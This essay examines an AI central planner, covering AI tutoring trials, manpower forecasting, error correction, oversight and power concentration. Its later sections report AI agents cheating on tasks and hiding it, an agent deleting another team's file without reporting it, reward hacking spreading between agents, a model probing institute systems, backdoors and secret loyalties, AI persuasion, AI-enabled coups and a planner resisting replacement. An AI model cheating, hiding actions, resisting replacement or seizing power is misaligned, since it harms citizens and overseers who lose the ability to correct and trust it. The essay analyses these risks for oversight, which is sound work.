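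Many schoolchildren make little use of AI tutors. Oreopoulos and Low followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In their remedial maths sessions, some year groups practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints instead of answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 a year, about as much as expected from the website without AI. The typical pupil sent the tutor no messages on two thirds of practice days, and asked for help in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. In another trial, described in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), most children barely used an AI reading tutor. Human helpers got them to use it more, but their scores didn't improve measurably. A superintelligent tutor would explain fractions better and might hold a child's attention better, but these trials suggest that a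 lack of good explanations wasn't what held the children back.

Two university trials published in late 2026 reached opposite results. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Jing Liu and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 and activity on the course website by 0.90, perhaps because students used the tutor in place of other course activities. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. Some built practice exams, and others had students question simulated managers or clients. Across about 7,200 students, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, though the plausible range ran from almost zero to more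 than half a standard deviation.

Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students. This is Hayek's argument applied to classrooms, and it counts against a planner that would give every class the same tutor. But no class in their trial received a standard tutor for comparison, so the trial can't show that local design made the difference. Teachers also don't always use AI well. FutureEd describes an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils in Turkish private schools, in which teachers' use of AI made pupils less engaged. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, suspects that teachers used it to churn out lesson materials instead of improving their own.

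### Twelve years of school

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University collected 52 experiments and similar studies in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) and concluded that nobody yet knows whether students' gains from AI last. The new studies that found lasting gains retested students only three days to a week later.

Whether pupils keep their gains from tutoring matters a great deal over a whole education. Suppose a tutor adds 0.07 standard deviations every year for 12 years. If pupils keep everything they gain, they finish 0.84 standard deviations ahead, enough to move a pupil from the middle to the 80th percentile. If half of their lead disappears each year, they never get more than 0.14 ahead, which is about the 56th percentile. A one-year trial would give the same result in both cases.

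The trials also added AI to the education of people who had already learned to read, argue and persist from other people. They can't show how having an AI tutor from the age of five affects someone, such as whether she will keep working on a hard problem without hints. A 12-year trial could, but developers would have replaced the tutor many times before it ended. A government that wants AI to teach children throughout school will therefore have to start before it has the evidence. It can limit the risk by testing pupils without AI every year and by keeping enough trained teachers to return to human teaching.

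### El Salvador and the Emirates

In December 2025, El Salvador's government and Elon Musk's company xAI announced that they would bring xAI's chatbot, Grok, to more than 5,000 state schools and over a million pupils within two years, according to NDTV's *El Salvador to Use Musk's Grok in Public Education*.

In September 2026, President Nayib Bukele wrote that schools with AI tutors had matched the German and Swedish averages in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, traces this claim to a pilot in 171 schools, where pupils took a school-level version of the test in June. The pilot began before the agreement with xAI, so its results cannot be used to evaluate that agreement.

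After critics objected, Bukele conceded that the 1,198 pupils tested did not represent the country (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). The government had picked schools with adequate buildings, internet connections and willing communities, and had trained their teachers. Teacher attendance in the pilot rose from 76 to 97 percent (El Salvador in English, 2026), which would probably have helped pupils learn more even without AI.

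The national PISA results came out a few days later. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) reports that Salvadoran pupils had gained 12 points in science, three in maths and two in reading since 2022. Pupils took the tests in 2025, too early for the results to show whether the xAI programme works. The government has already extended the reform to more than 1,000 schools and plans to reach the rest within 18 months. It could still measure what the tutors add by choosing at random which schools get them first, and giving the others the same training and equipment in the meantime.

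The United Arab Emirates has a different kind of programme, which teaches pupils about AI but doesn't require AI to do the teaching. From the 2025–26 school year, it made AI a subject in state schools from kindergarten to the final year, with lessons on how the technology works and how to use it responsibly. The government introduced the subject across all its schools at once, so it has no similar pupils without the lessons for comparison.

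### Training people for jobs that may not exist

Running a school system also means deciding how many people to train for each occupation. The Soviet Union tried to derive these numbers from its economic plan. Ministries reported how many engineers, doctors and other specialists they would need, planners set the number of student places to match, and most graduates then had to work for about three years where the state sent them. This is called manpower planning, and non-communist planners used it too. In the 1960s, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used expected output to forecast how many educated workers six Mediterranean countries would need.

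A small error in such a forecast can cause a large error in the number of school places. Suppose a country has 10,000 engineers and expects output to grow by half in ten years. If each engineer supports as much output as before, it will need 15,000. Because 2,500 of the current engineers will retire by then, it trains 7,500 new ones. But new machines then let each engineer support 30 percent more output, so the country needs only about 11,500 and should have trained about 4,000. The planners overestimated the total needed by 30 percent, but trained nearly twice as many new engineers as the country needed.

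In 1973, the economists Bashir Ahamad and Mark Blaug reviewed forecasts from several countries and found that many were badly wrong, often because they assumed a fixed link between output and jobs. Soviet ministries also asked for more specialists than they needed, as factories did with materials. By the 1980s, many Soviet engineers were doing the work of technicians or clerks.

Students who choose for themselves make mistakes too. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Freeman described how American students crowded into engineering when salaries were high, then graduated together a few years later and pushed salaries down, which discouraged the next group. A planner with good forecasts could reduce these swings.

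AI makes it harder to forecast how many people to train for each job. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the work within five years. Following his advice would have worsened the shortage of radiologists that American and British hospitals still had nearly a decade later. AI had become very good at reading many kinds of scan by then, but radiologists also did other work.

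A superintelligent planner would have one advantage over Hinton, because it could decide which jobs to automate. It could leave nursing to people for 20 years and train exactly as many nurses as the new hospital needs. But if it later had machines that nursed better, it would have to withhold them from patients or break its promise to people who had trained for years. And if AI did almost all work better than people, as in Amodei's speculation about income, there would be few jobs to forecast.

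When nobody knows which skills will be useful, it is safer to teach broad subjects, let pupils specialise late and pay for adults to retrain, so that a wrong guess wastes a year rather than a career. Individual advice may also help. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) describes a programme in Lima that gives about 4,500 pupils in their last year of school an AI maths tutor and career coach. But if a coach served a national plan that was 2,000 nurses short, rather than the pupil, it would have reason to talk a girl into nursing even if she would hate it, and she might not be able to tell whose interests it served.

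### Educating the people who will judge the planner

A planner that ran every school could influence a whole generation in the same way. Those children would later vote on its plans, sit on citizens' panels and answer surveys about their lives, and its schools would have helped form the preferences by which they judged it.

Suppose young families rate their housing at 5 out of 10 because they live in flats and want gardens. The planner could build houses with gardens, or it could spend 20 years teaching children that gardens are wasteful and flats are sociable. Either policy might raise the rating to 8, but the lessons would be far cheaper, so a planner told to maximise satisfaction would choose them. The survey couldn't reveal the difference, because residents would give the higher rating sincerely in both cases. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed such "adaptive preferences" in his 1983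 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Parents and states already shape what children want, and much of this is simply good education. A boy who learns to enjoy novels gains a preference he didn't choose, but few people would say he had been wronged. Governments also shape students' views for their own benefit. Between 2004 and 2010, Chinese provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks at different times. The economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues compared Peking University students who had used the new books with others who had just missed them. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, much as the government had intended.

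The worry about an AI planner is that nobody else would influence children. The planner's influence alone isn't a decisive objection. Today, parents contradict teachers, teachers depart from the textbook, and voters can replace a government whose schools they attended. Soviet schools taught for about seventy years that communism was superior, but pupils could compare this with their grandparents' stories and the queues outside shops. An AI tutor that spoke to each child every day would learn which arguments worked on that child, and experiments on AI persuasion suggest that it could use them well. If the same planner also controlled the news and the family's other AI assistants, the child would have little to compare the lessons with.

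### One curriculum or several

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill called general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He wanted the state to require education, help poor families pay for it, and hold public examinations limited to facts, but not to control most schools. The Netherlands has a roughly similar arrangement. Since 1917 it has funded religious and other independent schools on the same terms as public ones, and about two thirds of pupils attend the independent schools. The state still sets core goals and national exams.

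A single curriculum has advantages. It can guarantee that a child in a poor district learns the same mathematics as everyone else, and that a child of strict religious parents hears about evolution. Parents can indoctrinate their children too. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which may have made it harder for those children to leave the community as adults.

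The main argument for having several curricula is that people can find mistakes by comparing them. For decades, many American schools taught children to guess unfamiliar words from pictures and context, although research favoured teaching them to sound words out. Mississippi began changing its approach in 2013, its reading scores rose, and other states followed. If one authority had set reading lessons for the whole country, no state could have tried a different approach for others to copy. A superintelligence might not make that particular mistake, but there is no comparable research showing which values to teach.

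Having many schools would give less protection if they all used the same AI. Northcutt and colleagues found that the conversational teaching habits of AI tutors clustered by the company that made them, with no overlap between companies. Two schools using the same company's tutors could therefore give very similar lessons. A government that wants variety needs tutors from several developers, and schools that are free to reject all of them. El Salvador has made a start on the first of these. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) lists two suppliers besides Grok.

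A country could combine the two approaches by requiring all schools to teach a common core of reading, mathematics, science and how its government works, while letting different schools teach history, religion and ethics in their own ways. If it let the planner run some schools, it could assign places in them by lottery among the families who applied. Years later, researchers could compare the opinions and exam results of the lottery's winners and losers. Both groups would use the same hospitals and buses, so if the planner's pupils approved of the planner much more than the others did, its lessons would probably be the reason.

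## Finding and correcting the planner's mistakes

Most ways of discovering a bad policy depend on some people doing something different or being free to object. For example, researchers can use a school lottery to learn how a planner's lessons affect pupils because some children go to other schools. Central planning can reduce both variety and the freedom to object, so a planner's mistakes might last longer than people's even if it made fewer of them.

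### How mistakes come to light now

Mistakes often come to light without anyone having the job of looking for them. Tenants notice that rents are lower in the next city, and a company that makes something nobody wants runs out of money. Voters dismiss a government, judges stop an unlawful practice, and reporters publish what officials would rather hide. People can also move away. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice", and warned that exit can weaken voice. For example, the people who care most about bad schools are often the first to leave, so the schools lose their loudest critics.

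A single planner removes comparison, bankruptcy and exit almost by design. If every region follows one plan, nobody can see what a different plan would have done. Bankruptcy stops working when one authority pays for everything, because it can always cover a loss. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint" and used it to explain why socialist factories could lose money for years without closing. Moving to the next town doesn't help if the plan covers both towns, although people could still emigrate if the planner ran only one country.

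Elections, courts and newspapers could survive, but they would be less able to correct the planner's mistakes. Voters could dismiss the officials who supervise the planner, but they couldn't dismiss the planner itself without another way to run the hospitals. Newspapers would need sources the planner didn't control. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. During the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people, local officials exaggerated harvests and no newspaper could contradict them. By Sen's account, the government at one point believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. A planner with sensors in every barn would not have made that error, but a free press also helps when a government knows people are starving and would prefer to ignore it.

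### Fifty regions or one planner

Suppose a country has 50 regions that each choose their own housing policy, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of making a serious error. On average, five regions make one. If a single planner chooses for all 50 regions and has a 10 percent chance of making the same serious error in every region, the average is also five.

| | 50 separate regions | One planner |
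|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that no region fails | 0.5 percent | 90 percent |
| Chance that ten or more regions fail | 2 percent | 10 percent |
| Chance that all 50 fail | practically zero | 10 percent |

Nine times out of ten, the planner's country has no failures, which is almost never true of a country with separate regions. But regions that fail can learn what to do instead from about 45 others, whereas nobody in the planner's country can see an alternative at work when the planner fails.

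How much this matters depends on how long errors last. If a failing region needs five years to notice its neighbours' success and copy it, the expected harm is 25 region-years of bad housing policy. If the planner needs 20 years to find the same error because it has no other policy to compare with its own, the expected harm is 100 region-years. To do as well as the separate regions, the planner would have to cut its chance of error to 2.5 percent or find its errors within five years. A superintelligence might manage either. But even if the expected harm were equal, the planner would be more dangerous where a country can't recover from the error, since the separate regions would almost never all make it at once.

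The example also makes the regions look better than they are, because their errors are seldom independent. Many American states made the same mistake about teaching reading, and 50 regions that all took advice from one AI model could also fail together.

### Many centres of government

The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom spent much of their careers studying places with many independent authorities. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues described American metropolitan areas as "polycentric", or many-centred. Reformers at the time wanted to merge overlapping towns, school boards and water districts into single large governments because they assumed the overlap was wasteful.

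Elinor Ostrom, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, tested that assumption on police forces. Around 1970 she and her students compared three small suburbs of Indianapolis that had their own police with similar neighbourhoods next door served by the much larger city force. Residents of the suburbs generally reported better service, including faster responses. Ostrom and her husband, Vincent, still saw a need for larger authorities, because a crime laboratory works best when many towns share it and a river needs an authority that covers everyone who pollutes it. They wanted authorities of different sizes, so that people who got bad service from one authority could compare it with others or turn to another.

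One reply is that a planner could run better regional trials than independent regions provide. Independent regions differ in wealth, climate and much else, so it is often unclear why one of them did well. Governments rarely run randomized trials of their policies, but a planner could choose 25 of the 50 regions at random, try a new housing policy there, and copy it everywhere if it worked.

China has come closest to testing policies on a large scale before adopting them nationally. The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied more than 600 policy trials that its central ministries had started since 1980. Over 80 percent of the trials took place in sites that were more prosperous than average. Local politicians also put in extra effort while the ministries were watching. As a result, many policies looked better in the trials than they turned out to be nationally. A planner that wanted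 accurate results could avoid favoring prosperous places by choosing sites at random.

A planner would find it harder to try something it considered wrong. In 1978 farmers in the Chinese village of Xiaogang secretly divided their collective land among households, which was illegal. Harvests rose sharply, and within a few years the government had let most of the country's farmers do much the same. No ministry would have proposed that trial. A planner would also judge every trial by its own objective, so it could learn better ways to meet that objective but not that the objective was wrong. Independent regions, by contrast, can disagree about what counts as success.

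### Too much to read, and too easy to approve

Without independent regions, finding errors depends much more on official overseers, who will have far too much to read. Suppose a planner makes 100,000 decisions a day and inspectors examine 500 of them at random. If 1 percent of decisions are bad, the inspectors will find about five and know that something is wrong. But if only one decision that day is catastrophic, they have a 0.5 percent chance of seeing it. Inspectors who check each decision separately could also miss conflicts between decisions, such as a new hospital on a road that another part of the plan is about to close.

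Overseers also get used to agreeing. If a planner is right 999 times in 1,000, an official who approves everything unread will be right just as often, with very little work. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 46 percent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. A more reliable planner would probably make this problem worse, because its overseers would get less practice at spotting mistakes.

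Airports partly address this problem with software that sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. A government could likewise mix a few deliberately bad plans in with the real ones. If officials approved most of the bad plans, the government would know that their approval of a real plan was little evidence that it was good.

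### A planner that pleases its inspectors

An attentive overseer could still miss misalignment, a gap between what an AI system pursues and what the people it serves want. During training, an automated grader scores a system's work, and the system may learn to aim for high scores instead of the result they are supposed to measure. As long as the grader rewards what people want, both aims lead to the same behaviour.

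Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

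A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on trivial matters of coding style. The versions tested were unfinished, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Still, the result suggests that training for capability alone can make a model respond more to what it believes its grader rewards.

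A planner with this fault could pass every inspection. If inspectors checked only waiting times in city hospitals, those would be excellent, but rural clinics could be poor without anyone knowing. More inspections would help only where inspectors could recognise good work. A better test is to change what the system believes about its inspectors and see whether its behaviour changes, as these researchers did. They trained the beliefs into the model rather than stating them in its instructions, because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted.

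### How often present systems cheat

Graders and inspectors also have to deal with cheating, in which a system technically completes a task but in a forbidden or useless way. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models do this across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

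Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Small differences between models could easily be chance, since the plausible range for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, so developers can evidently do a lot to reduce cheating. Even the best rate, 0.8 percent, would be a problem for a planner. If that rate carried over, a planner making a million decisions a day would cheat in 8,000 of them.

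In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether AI models cheat on cybersecurity tasks and whether they admit it. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear trend as models became more capable. When asked afterwards, models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried to get into the institute's systems from a computer elsewhere on the internet. It set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI can still catch much of this cheating with an AI monitor and people who read the records, but expects these methods may work less well on more capable models.

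Catching an agent that cheats may not be enough if other agents have seen what it did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. About a third cheated when the record was empty, and 94 percent did after seeing an accepted cheat. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. When given a new problem and an empty record, 70 percent of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat still cheated, compared with 32 percent of the others. If a planner consisted of thousands of agents with shared records, its engineers would have to remove examples of cheating from those records as well as correct the agent responsible.

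### When no agent feels responsible

Teams of agents can also go wrong without any agent cheating. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

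An agent working alone usually put more weight on safety than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents, compared with one to five points lower for two weaker models. But when the task was to recommend news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A government therefore couldn't predict how safely a planner's teams would behave from tests of a single agent or from the model's capability.

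In the sepsis teams, agents mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the single agent's advantage, though they explained much less in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions stressed safety. The most effective fix combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any part of it.

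That remedy is easy to apply, and a planner should probably have it, because the agent that chooses a hospital site may otherwise assume that another agent has checked the ambulance routes. But Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and focused on the behaviour of a single agent. If the planner's agents all had the wrong objective, a safety lead with the same objective would enforce it.

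### A public that the planner can persuade

Even if overseers find a mistake, the planner may be able to persuade them that it isn't one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid research, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

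AI seems to have won largely by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Limiting how much a planner can say before a vote might therefore reduce its advantage, but it would also limit useful explanation. In a large 2025 study, some of the same researchers found that methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

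Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, offer some reassurance. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some voters, the chatbot covertly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of about one percentage point in a vote, too small to distinguish from zero, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

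The hidden persuasion had little effect because the chatbot had few chances to attempt it. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would need to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

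A planner would have many more chances to persuade people than a chatbot has. People would come to it about their rent, their operation or their child's school place, and each time it would have a natural reason to defend its policy. Citizens also could not switch to another planner the way annoyed customers can switch chatbots. Both studies, though, measured persuasion with nobody arguing the other side. If a rival system could answer each of the planner's claims at the same length and speed, the planner's advantage might shrink considerably. Without such a rival, a vote taken just after everyone had talked to the planner would be weak evidence of whether the plan was good.

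### Keeping correction possible

Developers say they train their systems to accept correction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation for how the company's models should behave, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. It also lists human agency among its values. Anthropic makes a similar claim about Claude. The low cheating rates of both companies' newest models suggest that this training has some effect. But a model that acted only to get its grader's approval would also pass the training, so a government would still need safeguards that work even if the training has failed.

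One way to find the planner's mistakes is to try each policy in a few regions before using it everywhere, but this delays the benefits of policies that work. If a new treatment policy would save 1,000 lives a year nationally, testing it on a tenth of the country for two years would mean about 1,800 avoidable deaths elsewhere. A trial can also miss harm that takes longer to appear than the trial lasts. And a planner that knew which regions were being inspected could take special care of them, so an independent statistics office should choose the sites and collect some of the results without announcing which.

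Expiry dates take less effort. The planner's authority over housing, for example, could end after four years unless the legislature voted to renew it, so its supporters would have to make the case again. This makes long-term investment riskier, since builders can't know who will set the rules in year five. The main weakness is that renewal can become routine. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers an expiry date in 2005. It then made 14 of them permanent and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Legislators would nearly always renew the planner's authority too if they had no other system ready.

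Rival AI systems could criticize the planner or replace it. Boaz Barak argues for AI monitors in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). A monitor can read every document in a ministry, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so a government could show the monitor secrets that it would not show a person. Barak also wants courts, legislators, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong AI of their own. He thinks monitoring can work because present models fail in ways related to their task and don't work together towards a hidden goal, though he accepts that this could change.

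Running several systems costs more, and they may disagree about matters that nobody else can judge. They are also less independent than they look if developers train them on similar data, or if one learns from another's records. Barak's approach also needs trustworthy systems to stay ahead of untrustworthy ones. Mowshowitz objects that this would require limiting the speed of AI progress, which Barak does not know a good way to do.

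A human veto is the most direct safeguard, but it will sometimes block a good plan, and it slows down every decision it covers. Its main weakness is that reviewers can start approving out of habit, as the radiologists did. A panel that reviews 2,000 decisions a week will approve nearly all of them, but a panel that reviews only the 20 hardest to reverse has time to question them. Someone other than the planner has to choose those 20. The panel should also be able to reject a decision without proving the planner wrong, because the planner would usually win that argument.

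All these safeguards depend on a working fallback. A country would have to keep paying planners, teachers and judges whom it seldom needed, and keep its records in a form that people could use. But skills fade without practice. After four Polish clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28 to 22 percent within months. The study, published in 2025, wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. Regular drills would help, such as running one region without the planner for a month each year. If that region's hospitals couldn't cope, the country would learn that it couldn't dismiss the planner in practice, even though it had the legal right to.

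AI companies face the same problem as they hand more of their research to AI. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that worked on the o3 study with OpenAI, has warned about this kind of handoff. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo wants governments to get reports on how much of their research companies have automated. Companies would have to reveal some commercial secrets, and a percentage alone wouldn't show whether their staff still understood the work. The reports would be more useful if they also included how long each company could continue its research with its AI agents switched off.

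## Preventing a few people or one system from taking power

If a country can't manage without its planner, whoever gives the planner orders can rule the country, even if the planner never makes a mistake. Leon Trotsky, who helped found the Soviet state and then lost a struggle to control it, described this danger in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937). He wrote that where the state is the only employer, the old rule "who does not work shall not eat" gives way to "who does not obey shall not eat". Hayek quoted the passage in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he argued that central planning tends to end in dictatorship.

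History only partly supports the idea that central economic planning leads to dictatorship. Augusto Pinochet ran Chile as a dictatorship while selling state companies to private owners. During the Second World War, the British government rationed food, told many people where to work and decided what most factories made, yet voters removed Winston Churchill from office in 1945. But Britain's planners depended on millions of people to dig coal and check ration books, and those people could strike, stall or vote. A superintelligent planner might need very few workers, so strikes and stalling might do little to limit its power.

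### People who use the planner to seize the state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup needs people to block the roads and run the television stations, and some coups have failed because those people refused. When right-wing troops occupied Berlin in March 1920, senior civil servants ignored their orders, the central bank wouldn't give them money, and a general strike shut down the city, so the coup collapsed within days. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt to remove Mikhail Gorbachev soon failed. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the Chinese army replaced him and went ahead, killing at least several hundred people.

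If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials, there may be no people left to refuse an illegal order. Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to carry out such an order, each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. If the commanders decide independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one refuses. If 20 copies of one model command the units and all decide alike, the chance is only 10 percent. Real officers don't decide independently either, since many wait to see which side is winning. A model that always refused illegal orders would be safer than any human army, so the outcome depends largely on who trains the model.

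That person could also hide a loyalty in it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish a backdoor, in which a secret trigger sets off harmful behaviour, from a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model secretly works for someone all the time, without a trigger. They think backdoors are already feasible, but that current models lack the awareness and skill to scheme on someone's behalf. In an experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Davidson and colleagues add that if AI systems build their own successors, a secretly loyal model could pass on its loyalty.

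Even an honest system would be dangerous if only one group could use it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours how a small lead could grow. If one company's AI is at level 1.1, its rival's is at level 1, and both double every year, the leader stays 10 percent ahead. But better AI may speed up research, so that a system at level 1 improves by 100 percent in a year and one at level 2 by 200 percent. The leader would then be 27 percent ahead after two years and at about two and a half times its rival's level after four.

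In a society planned by AI, a coup could look like ordinary administration and require no military force. A president might persuade the legislature to save money by connecting the police, the army and the payments system to the planner. A year later, an emergency decree might let her office give the planner orders directly. If a court ruled against the decree, the planner could stop paying the judges and send fuel only to loyal districts.

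Nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup, so warnings about one rely on older coups and on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. The forecasts matter most for the use of force, because armies still consist mainly of people. Until machines can hold a street or guard a prison, even a plotter with a very capable AI adviser will need soldiers. But Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough, so a plotter wouldn't have to automate the whole army.

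### A planner that takes control itself

A plotter who seized power this way would have to trust the AI after pushing aside the people who could have kept it in check. If the AI were misaligned, it could then keep the power for itself. It might also take power without a plotter. For example, an AI planner that pursues short hospital waiting times above everything else has a reason to stop people from replacing it, because its replacement might pursue a different goal.

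An AI planner could become misaligned inside the company that builds it, before any government installs it. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research describe how companies are delegating their own research to AI agents. Agents start by doing the work, then review each other's work, and may eventually decide what to research and which models to release. If one generation of agents is misaligned, it could corrupt the next generation's training or tamper with the tests that should catch the fault. The next generation would then be misaligned too, and more capable, which Pistillo and colleagues call a "misalignment cycle".

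Claude reportedly writes more than 90 percent of new code at Anthropic and led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February 2026. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged records, which is at most one in a million of all records. This is worrying because the monitors are themselves AI systems and may not be reliable. Standard tests also recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

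People still set the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model, so they could stop the cycle if they noticed it. Pistillo and colleagues cite companies that expect agents to develop their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028, though the companies have a commercial interest in making this seem close.

In 2026, agents from all the leading companies were involved in what Pistillo and colleagues call "bounded" losses of control, which are serious but possible to contain. Some agents tried to hack government websites and other companies. Breaking into a website takes far less capability than taking over a country, but the incidents are evidence that developers can't always keep agents within limits. An AI planner would also have access to much more than these agents did, including the power supply and the statistics people use to judge its work.

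### When the state no longer needs its citizens

People could also lose power without anyone trying to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Taxes come largely from people's work, and armies need willing soldiers. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and motivated troops had reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. This dependence may do more than elections to keep a state on its people's side.

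In the process they describe, people lose power without anyone plotting to take it. A company replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper, and its competitors follow or go out of business. Governments do the same with clerks, analysts and eventually soldiers, partly for fear of falling behind other countries. As wages shrink, governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, so they lose little revenue if citizens are badly educated or angry. Automated police get better at predicting protests and breaking them up. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to explain the law and how to change it.

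Attempts to fix this problem can make it worse. If the state gives everyone an income to replace lost wages, people depend more on a state that has less need of them. Making each AI system obedient wouldn't solve the problem either, because it could arise even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues think people might live well for a long time while losing any real influence. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until ordinary people struggle to afford necessities.

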